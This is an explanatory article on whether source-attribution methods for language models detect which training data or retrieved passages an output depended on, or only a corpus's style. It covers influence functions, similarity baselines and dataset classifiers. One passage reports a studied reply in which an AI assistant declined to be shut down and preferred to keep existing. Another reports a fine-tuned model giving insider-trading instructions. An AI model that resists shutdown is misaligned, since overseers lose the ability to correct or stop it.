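# Does source attribution identify where a model's output came from, or only the style of a corpus?

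## What it means for an output to come from a source

A source attribution is a claim that a language model's output came from, or depended on, a named document, collection or passage. Some tools search the training data for matching text. Others use the model's parameters to estimate how much each training document influenced the output. Chatbots that search the web attach citations to their answers. People rely on attributions to check facts, find the data behind a model's errors and argue over who deserves payment.

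An output's provenance is its actual history, meaning which data the developer trained the model on or gave it, and which of that data the output depended on. The finished text carries no record of this. Training compresses the data into the model's parameters, and *DebugLM* (2026), which proposes building source labels into the model, points out that the explicit link to the sources is lost by the time the model answers a question. An attribution is therefore usually an inference, and it may be based on corpus style, which is the recognisable genre, register, vocabulary, formatting and typical topics of a collection of text. A method that recognised only that style would often name a plausible source without detecting anything about what the model had used.

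### Two newspapers and four relations

Suppose that newspaper A, a local daily, breaks the story that a harbour bridge will close for eight months because inspectors found cracks in a support. Newspaper B, a national tabloid, retells the story in its house style, with one-sentence paragraphs and "bosses" for the council's officials. A developer trains a model on both articles. Somebody asks the model why the bridge is shut, and it correctly mentions the cracks, in short sentences that call the officials "bosses". An attribution tool names B's article as the source. Whether the tool is right depends on what it means for an output to come from a source.

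Copied news like this is common. The detector in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 sampled English news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. In a test, it found 92% of edited reprints but none of the rewrites, which shared almost no wording with their originals. B's article is a rewrite, so a search for matching text would probably not connect it to A's.

At least four relations could lie behind the word "source", and the example pulls them apart.

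*Presence* means that the developer trained on the document. Both articles were present, and anyone with a copy of the training data could confirm it. Presence does little to identify the source of an output, since millions of documents about other things were present too.

*Resemblance* is similarity between the output and a document, which one can measure without knowing whether the model used the document. B's article resembles the answer far more than A's does. An article about cracks in another bridge that B published after training ended might also resemble the answer far more than A's does.

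A document *supports* an output when it states or entails what the output says. A's article and B's article both support the answer. The inspectors' own report also supports it, though the model may never have seen that report.

*Dependence* means that the output would have differed without the document. Reading the answer alongside the two articles, however closely, does not show whether it depends on either of them.

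The tool's verdict holds for presence, resemblance and support, but whether it holds for dependence is still open. Much confusion arises because two research communities use "attribution" for different relations in this list. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named the two uses separately in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution finds documents that support an output, whether the output matches their wording, paraphrases them or follows logically from them. It doesn't depend on which model produced the output, so the same documents would corroborate the same sentence from a different model. Contributive attribution measures how much a training source mattered to a particular model, relative to a model trained without that source.

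A reader checking whether the bridge is closed needs only corroboration, which either newspaper can provide. If B's publisher bills the developer, the dispute is about whether B contributed to the output.

### What "without the source" means

Defining dependence precisely requires a few terms from training. The *corpus* is the collection of texts that the developer trains the model on. As the model goes through the corpus, it predicts each next word or word-piece. The *loss* measures how bad these predictions are, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The *gradient* gives, for each of the model's parameters, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training repeatedly uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the parameters saved at one point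 in training. Influence functions, the best-known family of contributive scores, use gradients computed at checkpoints. The *random seed* fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, mainly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. *Retraining* means running the training process again, for instance with one document left out. The resulting change in the model's behaviour is that document's *removal effect*.

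Two training runs on identical data with different random seeds produce somewhat different models, and those differences can be larger than the effect of removing one document. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that a small network's outputs varied from run to run and spread over almost the same range whichever single example was missing, so the effect of removing one showed only in averages over very many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs of a small model to measure the individual effects of 50 training examples. Each of 50 seeds had one run on the full data and 50 runs that each omitted one of the examples. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and the order and batching of their data.

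Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wrote dependence down as a difference of averages. For a training document x and some other text y,

infl(x ⇒ y) = average of M(y) over models trained with x − average of M(y) over models trained without x,

where M(y) is the share of next tokens in y that a model predicts correctly. They estimated it by training 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some two million documents, and then sorting the models by whether x had been in their quarter.

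A measure of this kind tracks predictions, which depend on wording as well as content. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "3,475 kilometers" when asked for the diameter of the moon. Suppose the model trained without some source would say "3,475,000 meters". The loss on the original wording may have gone up, but the claim is the same, so the source did not contribute under their proposed test of changed meaning. If the retrained model said "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source would count as contributive, because the answer no longer gives the exact figure. At the time, they knew of no method that tested for changes in meaning, and existing methods used loss. For the newspapers, a high contributive score for B might therefore reflect the bosses and the short paragraphs but not the cracks.

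The word "without" is also ambiguous. Contributive attribution changes only the corpus, deleting A's article and leaving B's in place, even though B would have had nothing to retell if A had never published. One could also give A's article slightly less weight, or replace it with another. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, treat these as distinct questions and warn that an estimate for one does not support conclusions about another.

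### One article, two articles, an archive

If the model can learn the fact from either article alone, and B's house style appears in thousands of B's other articles and nowhere else, retraining would have these results.

| Left out of the corpus | The fact in the answer | B's style in the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B's article on the bridge | stays, because A's article states it | stays, because B's other articles show it |
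| A's article | stays, because B's article states it | stays |
| Both articles | goes | stays |
| Everything B published | stays, because A's article states it | goes |

On these assumptions, the tool is wrong to name B's article, and it would have been just as wrong to name A's. The fact depends on the pair of articles, and the style depends on the archive. Whether an output "came from B" depends on whether the claim is about one document, a small group of documents or a whole collection, so an attribution that doesn't specify which is hard to judge.

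The awkward result for single documents is general. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves, in an idealised setting, that when two or more data points cover the same ground, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each gets a value of zero. The Shapley value instead adds the points in random order and credits whichever one covers the ground first. If m points cover ground worth ρ, each gets ρ/m, so the two newspapers would split the credit equally. This looks fairer to A, but the rule only divides credit and does not predict what would happen if one article were removed. *Integrated Influence* (2025) similarly argues that leaving one item out removes only the information unique to it, while the information it shares with other items remains.

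Zhang and colleagues saw the effect in real news text. Among roughly 38,000 articles with at least one near-duplicate in the corpus, those with more near-duplicates tended to have a smaller measured effect on the model's ability to predict them (a correlation of −0.39). A low contributive score can mean either that the model did not need the document's content or that the corpus contained another copy.

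Adding up the scores of individual documents does not solve this problem. Matlin and colleagues note that the sum does not equal the effect of the group, and that a broad category can hide documents with opposing effects.

### Passages fetched for the model

A source need not be in the training data. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search system fetches passages that seem relevant to the question and places them in the model's input, and the model answers from that input. In the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing*, Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) write the probability of an output y as P(y | M(x, E | T, θ)), where the model M, with parameters θ learned from training data T, receives a user's input x and external material E. Tracing the output to T and tracing it to E are separate tasks. Testing dependence on E takes much less computation, because one can delete a passage and ask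 again without retraining the model. One would use the same test to check whether a citation is faithful, meaning that the answer depended on the cited passage.

A retrieved passage can also be redundant. If the search system fetches a passage from B's article for a model that already learned the fact from A's, deleting the passage may change the answer's wording but not its content. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes this as the knowledge in the model's weights masking the passage's observable effect. It concludes that an attribution score is a property of the context and model together, so the same passage can matter to one model and not to another.

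Something close to the newspaper example has happened with search tools. *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), from the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, describes asking ChatGPT's search tool to identify a quotation from a New York Times article on an endangered whale species. The tool cited a website that had plagiarised the whole article. The Times blocked OpenAI's crawlers, so the copy may well have been the only version the tool could reach. The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that, in tests from February 2025, Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of Texas Tribune articles for three of ten queries. Such a citation can correctly identify the page the tool fetched and still credit somebody who did none of the reporting.

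### Two hypotheses and four cases

An attribution method's scores might track dependence, meaning they are high for sources without which the output would have differed. Or they might track corpus style, meaning they are high for any source that reads like the output. These two hypotheses often predict similar scores, because models tend to sound like the data they learned from.

To see where they part, vary the corpus a little. "Used" in the table means that the output depended on the document.

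| Case | Corpus and candidate source | Score if it tracks dependence | Score if it recognises style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar and used | The corpus has B's article and no other account of the closure; the candidate is B's article | high | high |
| Similar but unused | The corpus has A's article and B's archive, but the developer held back B's article on the bridge; the candidate is the held-back article | low | high |
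| Dissimilar but used | The same corpus; the candidate is A's article | high | low |
| Neither | Any of these corpora; the candidate is a soup recipe | low | low |

Only the two middle rows can distinguish the hypotheses. Both hypotheses predict that the tool will name B's article in the first row and will not name the recipe in the last, so those results favour neither, however often they are repeated. The middle rows share a corpus, so one training run can supply both tests. The model learns the fact from A and the style from B's archive, and the tests show which article the tool ranks higher.

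A tool might also score both articles high in that experiment. Neither hypothesis would describe this tool, because it would be responding to what the articles state, which is support. This matters because some benchmarks test for support. *DataDignity* (2026) tests whether methods can distinguish documents that support an answer from documents that only share its topic or vocabulary, and it describes the causal question about training as complementary. A method could do well on this benchmark and still give a high score to a supporting document the model never saw.

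Early evidence suggests that researchers cannot count on finding the middle cases by chance. In the small models that Zhang and colleagues trained, the strongest influences ran between near-identical texts. A training article about a former pope's memoir raised accuracy on an almost word-for-word report at another site by 12 percentage points. The gain was about 7 points between two accounts of the same ice hockey game in slightly different words, and under 4 between two reports of a turkey recall, one far more detailed than the other. High overlap in wording could usually explain a strong influence. The researchers suspected that more capable models would show influence between documents that share a meaning but hardly any words, and said that testing this would require pairs of texts built for the purpose.

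The same split can appear inside a single kind of data. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic tasks, each with a record of how it was generated. They looked for the tasks behind the model's behaviour on tests with a misleading shortcut. In the top 5% of the ranking produced by TracIn, a scoring method, shortcut tasks appeared at 1.81 times their base rate, against 1.60 times for an influence function. But when they removed each method's top-ranked shortcut tasks and retrained, removing the influence function's choices hurt performance more. Compared with removing random shortcut tasks, the gap was 0.030 on a standard performance measure, against 0.023 for TracIn. The differences are small and the model is not a language model. Still, the method that was better at finding the right kind of data was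 slightly worse at finding the items that mattered. Similarly, a tool might correctly identify B's archive but name the wrong article in it.

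## How similarity and influence scores are computed

What an attribution tool computes partly determines whether it picks the wrong article from the right archive. Some tools compare texts without using the model's parameters. Others use gradients to estimate how a small change in the training data would change the model. Style can affect both kinds of score, but in different ways.

### Comparing texts

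BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In attribution, the query is the model's output, usually with the question attached. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a simplified version in which a shared word counts once, however often the document repeats it. The score is then the sum, over the shared words t, of

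IDF(t) = log((C − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) + 1),

where C is the number of documents in the corpus and n(t) is the number that contain t. In a corpus of a million documents, a word that occurs in 990,000 of them adds about 0.01 to the score. A word that occurs in 20,000 adds 3.9, and one that occurs in 100 adds 9.2. If "bosses" were in 20,000 documents and the name of the harbour bridge in 100, the bridge's name would count more than twice as much as the tabloid's favourite noun.

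BM25 ignores word order and misses much of a register, such as sentence length and the choice of common words. It responds strongly to topic, so any article that names the bridge will score well, including one the developer held back from training.

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a separate neural network produces for a passage. The network is trained to give similar lists to passages with related meanings. A common way to compare two lists is by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used an embedding model called Gecko, with 768 numbers per passage, as a baseline alongside BM25. Embeddings can connect an answer to A's article even if the two share few words. But the calculation doesn't separate what a passage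 states from its genre and tone, so a high cosine could reflect either. Like BM25, Gecko would give the same score whichever language model had written the answer.

Some tools use the language model's own internal representations instead. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or word-piece), and averaging over the tokens gives one list for the passage. Steerling-8B, a model that Guide Labs designed to be interpretable, uses this method (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). The system splits an answer into chunks and averages the model's representation over each one. A small network then converts each average into the format of an index of the training data, and the system returns the indexed chunks with the highest cosine similarity to the result. A different embedding model produced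 the index, so the system uses the language model's own representations only for the answer.

Madsen and colleagues state that this training-data attribution retrieves similar text. They call it a "scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account" and say the calculation that influence functions require is intractable at their scale. Every retrieved chunk comes from the training corpus because the index contains only training data. The score measures only how closely the chunk resembles the answer.

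### From a document's weight to a score

Influence functions come from robust statistics, a field that studies how much an estimate depends on individual data points. They estimate the removal effect of a single document, which researchers measure by leave-one-out retraining. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation. Here L(z, θ) is the loss on document z of a model with parameters θ, and the derivation assumes that training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over n documents.

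1. Give document z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε = 0 gives the original model, and ε = −1/n removes z.
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero. As ε changes, the minimum moves, and the gradient must stay zero at the new minimum. This requires H · dθ/dε + g_z = 0, where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z and H is a matrix called the Hessian.
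3. Solving for the shift in the parameters gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_z.
4. The loss on the output q changes by its own gradient, g_q, multiplied by that shift. With ε = −1/n, removing z raises the loss on q by about (1/n) g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

Dropping the constant 1/n leaves the influence score:

influence(z, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

The influence score is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the gradient for the training example z. A positive score means that the model would have given the output a lower probability without z.

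The Hessian describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction as the parameters move. Dropping one document barely shifts the minimum in a steep direction, because many documents would get worse predictions if the parameters moved that way. It can shift the minimum a long way in a flat direction, where few documents constrain the parameters. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian shrinks the components in the steep directions and leaves those in the flat directions large.

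Correcting for curvature might help separate fact from style. Thousands of B's articles share its house style, while only two articles in the corpus mention the cracks, so the style might lie in a steep direction and the fact in a flat one. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which correcting for curvature favours influence specific to a concept over directions that broadly perturb the model. The formula does not determine whether a particular newspaper's register lies in a steep direction, so that has to be tested empirically.

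The formula also does not require z to be in the training data. Grosse and colleagues define influence as the effect of adding an example, which may or may not match one already in the corpus. The estimate treats adding and removing an example as having equal and opposite effects. An influence score therefore estimates how a document would affect the model, and B's held-back article could score as high as it would if the developer had trained on it. An investigator has to check separately whether the document was in the training data.

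### An invented model with two parameters

Suppose a model had only two parameters, one controlling the tabloid register and the other the fact about the cracks. The numbers here are invented. The output's gradient is (1, 1), so its loss is equally sensitive to both parameters. One candidate document matches the output's style and has gradient (3, 0.2). The other is the source of the fact and has gradient (0.5, 1).

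| Score | Style match | Fact source | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain dot product | 3.2 | 1.5 | style match |
| With inverse Hessian (curvature 9 for register, 1 for fact) | 0.53 | 1.06 | fact source |
| Cosine of the gradients | 0.75 | 0.95 | fact source |
| Inverse Hessian and cosine together | 0.50 | 0.99 | fact source |

The plain dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so the style match scores 1 × 3 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.2. The inverse Hessian divides the register part by 9, which lowers the score to 3/9 + 0.2 = 0.53. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, so a long gradient no longer raises the style match's score, but it doesn't adjust for curvature.

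These corrections work here because of the particular numbers in the example. The inverse Hessian reverses the order only if the loss curves more than 3.125 times as sharply for register as for the fact. The result also depends on the output. A hundred words of tabloid prose with one mention of the cracks might have a gradient more like (3, 1), and then all four scores would rank the style match first. With the inverse Hessian alone, it would lead by 1.20 to 1.17. Chang and colleagues reduce this problem by computing the query's gradient only on the words that complete a factual prompt, such as "USA" after a prompt about the country a college is in, rather than on a whole paragraph of output.

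A document's gradient sums contributions from all its tokens, so long documents tend to have large gradients. Chang and colleagues found that without normalisation, the top results were often long and irrelevant. With normalisation, very short texts can rank too high. In the invented model, a fragment with gradient (0.05, 0.05) has a cosine of 1 with the output, the highest possible, although its plain dot product is only 0.1. Sindlinger and colleagues blame normalisation for fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." among the top results for factual queries.

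A cosine also no longer estimates the effect of removing a document. Chang and colleagues describe the normalised score as favouring documents whose effect on the query's loss is large relative to their effect on the overall loss. That may be a good way to find a specific source, but a score of 0.95 does not measure how much the answer would have changed without the document.

### Different treatments of the Hessian

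For a model with eight billion parameters, the Hessian has eight billion rows and eight billion columns. That matrix is too large to store, let alone invert, and the best-known methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

TracIn uses nothing in its place. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, started from the training run itself. Each time training used document z, the parameters moved and the loss on the output q rose or fell. The ideal score adds up these changes, counting a fall as positive. If training uses one document at a time, the scores of all the documents add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on q. But this would require knowing the output before training began, so the practical version goes back to a few saved checkpoints and adds up

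η × (g_q · g_z),

where η is the size of the training step and both gradients come from the checkpoint. This is the plain dot product, which favoured the style match in the invented model.

TracIn also handles near-copies better. Pruthi and colleagues note that removing one copy can show little effect while another remains in the training data. TracIn can give each copy a positive score, so both newspaper articles could get credit for the fact.

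The choice of checkpoints affects the scores. Gradients shrink late in training as the loss flattens, and on a small digit-recognition model, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. Chang and colleagues suspect a similar problem with common facts. If the model learned a fact early, the fact's gradient at the end of training may be too small to identify the documents the model learned it from.

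TRAK shrinks the gradients before it estimates curvature, as Deng, Hu and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Data Attribution* (2025). It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which produces a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving dot products between gradients. It then estimates high curvature in directions where the shortened training gradients tend to be large. The resulting curvature matrix is small enough to invert.

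K-FAC keeps more of the Hessian's structure. It starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of the matrix would have a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces these with two matrices of a million entries each. Grosse and colleagues used a refinement called EK-FAC, which re-estimates the curvature in each direction.

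TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, divides each entry in a gradient by its typical size during training, so that a few unusual parameters do not dominate. It then uses a random projection to reduce the gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature and normalises the result.

The curvature correction in TrackStar addresses one kind of style, the template shared by the test questions. When the researchers estimated curvature from the training data alone, many of the top-ranked documents resembled that template. They therefore mixed in a second estimate from the test questions' gradients, which gives less weight to whatever the questions have in common. They set the mixture to reduce the weight of roughly the 1,000 components most specific to the task. The same method could in principle discount a newspaper's house style, but it would require a set of outputs that share the style and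 differ in their facts.

Even with an approximate Hessian, the method needs a gradient for every candidate document. Grosse and colleagues note that computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. For some queries, they first used BM25 to select 10,000 candidates. They warn that this step significantly biases the results because it excludes documents that influenced the model but share few words with the output. The filter could remove a document like A's article before anybody computed its influence. TrackStar avoids the filter by storing a shortened gradient for each document and reusing it for every query.

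### Why the estimate can differ from retraining

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, and that this minimum is the only one. Neither assumption holds for a typical neural network. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining on several kinds of model and task, including language modelling. The estimates matched the retraining results well for logistic regression, a simple model with a single minimum, but poorly for neural networks.

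Bae and colleagues split the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into five parts, three of which accounted for most of it. The first comes from the starting point. An influence function follows the minimum from the trained model's current parameters, whereas retraining starts from fresh parameters and may settle in a different minimum. The second comes from damping, a constant λ that analysts add to the curvature in every direction to make the matrix invertible. Damping also keeps the estimated parameters close to the current ones. The third arises because developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum, so a retrained model may differ partly because it trained for longer. The other two parts, which come from treating the change as linear and from solving the equations approximately, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

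They concluded that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question, which they named the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the parameters that minimise

(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the trained model's parameters, N is the number of training documents and Dᵢ measures how far the predictions on document i have moved from the trained model's. With negative ε, this makes the model worse at predicting z while holding its other predictions and its parameters near where they were. The influence score for this problem is g_qᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ g_z, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix and I is the identity matrix.

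For some purposes the substitute may be better than retraining. Bae and colleagues argue that the effect of longer training makes it harder to isolate one document's effect. But whether the model would have learned about the cracks without B's article is a question about a whole training run, and a small adjustment to the finished model may not answer it. Grosse and colleagues expected their estimates to miss large reorganisations during training. They checked their calculations against the response function but did not test how well that function captures training.

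Damping can also make the ranking favor style again. In the invented model, when λ is added to both curvatures, the fact source ranks first only while λ is below about 2.8. At λ = 3 the style match leads by 0.30 to 0.29, and at very large values the ranking returns to that of the plain dot product. Deng and colleagues note that analysts have no clear ground truth for choosing λ, and that the accuracy of influence functions is sensitive to the choice. Two analysts who choose different values could therefore name different sources for the same output of the same model.

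Often only the finished model is available, without its checkpoints or training code. For this case, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) propose a different standard in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, which is to train the model further and measure how sensitive it is to each document. They show that existing gradient-based methods all approximate this sensitivity in different ways. Methods without a Hessian were sometimes accurate, but became less so as the further training continued. Influence functions were more stable but, to the researchers' surprise, less accurate, so a more elaborate treatment of curvature does not guarantee a better estimate.

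### The early dispute over language models

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models with tens of billions of parameters. One of their queries was a reply in which an AI assistant declined to be shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training texts all shared short strings of words with the reply. One was a news report about a struggling government that had "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential texts shared few words with the reply. They included a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal talks to a crew member, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The researchers concluded that larger models generalise at a more abstract level.

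This is good evidence that the scores for the larger model were not just measuring shared wording. It is weaker evidence that the reply depended on the Hal scene, because nobody retrained the 52-billion-parameter model without it. A scene about a talking computer also shares a theme and a kind of character with the reply, and typical topics are part of corpus style. The search covered only a fraction of the corpus and only some of the model's layers. It also used the pretrained model, although the reply came from a version with further training as an assistant.

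Another of their findings is harder to explain by style or topic. Training texts had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. With the order reversed, the influence fell to nearly zero. BM25 ignores word order, so it would give both versions the same score, and a reader would say that both state the same fact. The influence scores therefore reflected something about how the model learns to predict text, beyond shared words and content.

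Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argued against influence functions in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two models of about seven billion parameters on small datasets and tested whether attribution methods could find the relevant examples. In most tests, influence functions did poorly and similarity between the model's internal representations did well. When Llama 2, one of the two models, was fine-tuned on 20 harmful and 20 harmless examples, the influence methods picked out a harmful example for 92.5% to 95% of harmful outputs. With 230 harmless examples, the figure fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, while representation similarity reached 97.7%.

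In one case, the model gave numbered instructions for insider trading, and an influence method called DataInf identified a harmless training example about recycling paper, also a numbered list, as the main source. Matching on style would produce this kind of mistake, but a single case can't show that the format was the reason.

How damaging these results are depends on what each test counted as a correct answer. In a test on emotions, Li and colleagues expected the most influential training example for a sad sentence to be another sad sentence. With Llama 2, representation similarity scored 88.5% on this test and the influence methods scored 27% to 33%. But a method could pass just by recognising the kind of text, and an example from another class might have mattered more. The harmful-data test has a firmer basis. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after training on the harmless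 examples alone, and with about 90% after training on the mixture. The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, so the influence methods' failure to find them counts against those methods. Representation similarity, however, could have succeeded just by recognising harmful text.

Later work made it easier to tell these possibilities apart. Chang and colleagues distinguished documents that state a fact from documents that raise its probability when the model trains on them, and found that different methods worked best for each. Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the text they could find with a chosen property, trained a second model on the rest, and kept only the test cases that this model got wrong. On those cases, influence functions found relevant data on average, but many of the top-ranked examples lacked the property.

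## Checking how much text style alone can identify

Representation similarity found Llama 2's harmful training examples, but it may only have detected harmful text. One test is to give the same task to a blind baseline, a classifier or search method that uses only the texts and has no access to the model. If the baseline does just as well, textual resemblance is enough to explain the result, and nobody has yet shown that the attribution method detects provenance.

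BM25 can serve as a blind baseline, but a classifier trained on the candidate sources is usually harder to beat because it can learn whatever distinguishes them.

### Running the check

Suppose somebody trains three models, each on a different newspaper's archive, and uses an attribution tool to identify which archive each output came from. Random guesses would be right a third of the time. Checking how much the text's style alone can identify takes four steps.

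1. Train a classifier to tell which newspaper published an article from the text alone, then give it the same outputs as the tool.
2. Match the archives for topic, date and format. If one newspaper mostly covers football, or its archive stops in 2019, both the classifier and the tool can succeed without recognising anything subtler.
3. Rewrite the articles and the outputs in a neutral register, retrain the classifier on the rewritten articles, and run both methods again.
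4. Credit the tool only with what it adds to the classifier.

If the tool is right about 80% of the outputs and the classifier about 78%, resemblance could explain almost all of the tool's success. If matching and rewriting lower the classifier's accuracy to 35% while the tool's stays at 80%, the tool is probably using something other than resemblance.

Subtracting one accuracy from the other is crude because the two methods may be right about different outputs, so it helps to look separately at the outputs the classifier got wrong. If the classifier scores 100%, the tool cannot do better, and the test is uninformative about the tool. Rewriting text to remove its style can also remove real evidence of dependence, such as a distinctive phrase that an output copied from its source.

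In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) make a version of this check a condition for interpreting any result. They audit models for contamination, meaning that the training data included benchmark questions. Their method compares how a model behaves on texts it was trained on and texts it was not, and a text-only classifier must first fail to separate the two sets. All six comparisons that drew the two sets from different corpora failed the check. Comparisons passed when the researchers split one corpus at random and continued training the model on one half.

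### Telling web datasets apart

A blind classifier can tell sources apart well even when they look alike to a person. Mansour and Heckel (2024) tested this in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, using seven large datasets for training language models. All seven consist of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Three of them, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, went through especially similar processing. Their makers selected pages by language, removed junk with simple rules and deleted duplicates.

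The classifier was a small language model with 160 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 160 million tokens from each dataset and tested it on 8,192 new texts from each. It assigned 74.8% of texts from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb to the right dataset, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With five datasets, it assigned 60.7% correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

On C4 and FineWeb alone, the classifier reached about 88% accuracy. Two machine-learning researchers studied examples from both datasets, then sorted 50 unlabelled texts from each with an average accuracy of 63%. A person's failure to see a stylistic link between an output and its supposed source is therefore poor evidence that the attribution method used anything other than style.

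To find out what the classifier relied on, Mansour and Heckel altered the C4 and FineWeb texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the texts.

| Change to the texts | Accuracy (guessing: 50%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, with format and structure kept | 83.2% |
| Rewritten, with length and content kept | 79.5% |
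| Rewritten, with most formatting avoided as well | 66.0% |
| Line breaks, list markers and extra spaces deleted, no rewriting | 72.4% |
| Reduced to counts of each word | 63.5% |

Changing the wording lowered the classifier's accuracy only a little, while removing the formatting lowered it much more. Some of that formatting did not come from the people who wrote the pages. The program used to extract text for DCLM-Baseline, another of the datasets, often inserts blank lines between sentences, and the classifier could tell DCLM-Baseline from any of the other six datasets at least 97% of the time.

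The classifier still beat guessing when formatting was removed, so formatting doesn't explain all of its accuracy. The datasets also differ in subject matter. FineWeb-Edu is mostly educational, and C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb contain more advertising than the others. The 66.0% accuracy that remained after the harshest rewriting could therefore reflect topic as much as register. Matching the texts for topic would help separate the two.

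### Corpus style in a model's output

The classifier also works on model-generated text. Mansour and Heckel took three models, each trained on a single dataset: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a smaller model on FineWeb-Edu. They prompted each model with one random token and collected 8,192 texts. A classifier trained only on the original datasets identified the correct dataset for 89.2% of the generated texts, compared with 89.8% for original texts.

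This is evidence about which corpus a model trained on, since a model writes like RefinedWeb because it trained on RefinedWeb. If an investigator knows that a model trained on exactly one of these three datasets, the classifier will usually identify the right one from a single output, without any access to the model. In the newspaper example, that would be enough to identify B's archive but not an article in it.

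Further training weakens the traces but doesn't remove them. A classifier choosing between RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline was right for 99.0% of original texts, 97.4% of outputs from models trained on each dataset, and 89.1% of outputs from versions of those models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Models also add their own traces. A separate classifier could distinguish a dataset's original texts from the corresponding model's outputs about 90% of the time.

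The outputs of a model trained on several sources might also show what proportion of its training data came from each. Mansour and Heckel tested this on two models with 1.3 billion parameters and known training mixtures, one of four sources and one of seven. They generated 2,048 texts from each model and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source. The counts roughly matched the true proportions for most sources. The main exception was C4, which is a filtered part of Common Crawl. The classifier assigned some Common Crawl text to C4, even for the four-source model, whose training mixture had no separate C4 component.

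Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, correct the counts for the classifier's known mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of news articles as news, but also 20% of novels. If π is the share of news in a model's output, the classifier will label a share

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)

as news. If it labels 62% of the output as news, then π is 60%. With more sources, the same reasoning gives the equation

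p = Cᵀπ,

where p lists the average share the classifier assigns to each source, π lists the true shares, and each row of the table C shows how the classifier divides up text from one source. Luo and colleagues find the shares that fit the equation best while staying non-negative and adding up to 100%.

An estimate's score is its overlap with the true training mixture, so an estimate with every share right scores 100%. The estimate for OLMo-1B, an open model with a published training mixture, scored 94.5%. It put web text at 84.0%, against a true 81.1%. The errors for smaller sources were much larger relative to their true shares. The estimate for scientific papers from arXiv was 0.09%, against a true 2.3%, and the estimate for Wikipedia was 2.04%, against a true 0.10%.

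Someone who had never seen the models could guess that each had trained only on web text. This guess would get an overlap score of 81.1% on OLMo-1B and 76.9% on OLMo-3, where LLMSurgeon scored 94.5% and 86.4%. On OLMo-2, which trained on 95.5% web text, the guess would score 95.5%, while LLMSurgeon scored 89.2%. So LLMSurgeon adds information about two of the three models, mostly about how large the biggest sources are.

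### When style points to the wrong source

All of these methods, including LLMSurgeon, choose from a fixed list of sources and cannot discover one outside it. If a third newspaper used B's house style and its archive wasn't on the list, the classifier would probably pick B, perhaps with high confidence.

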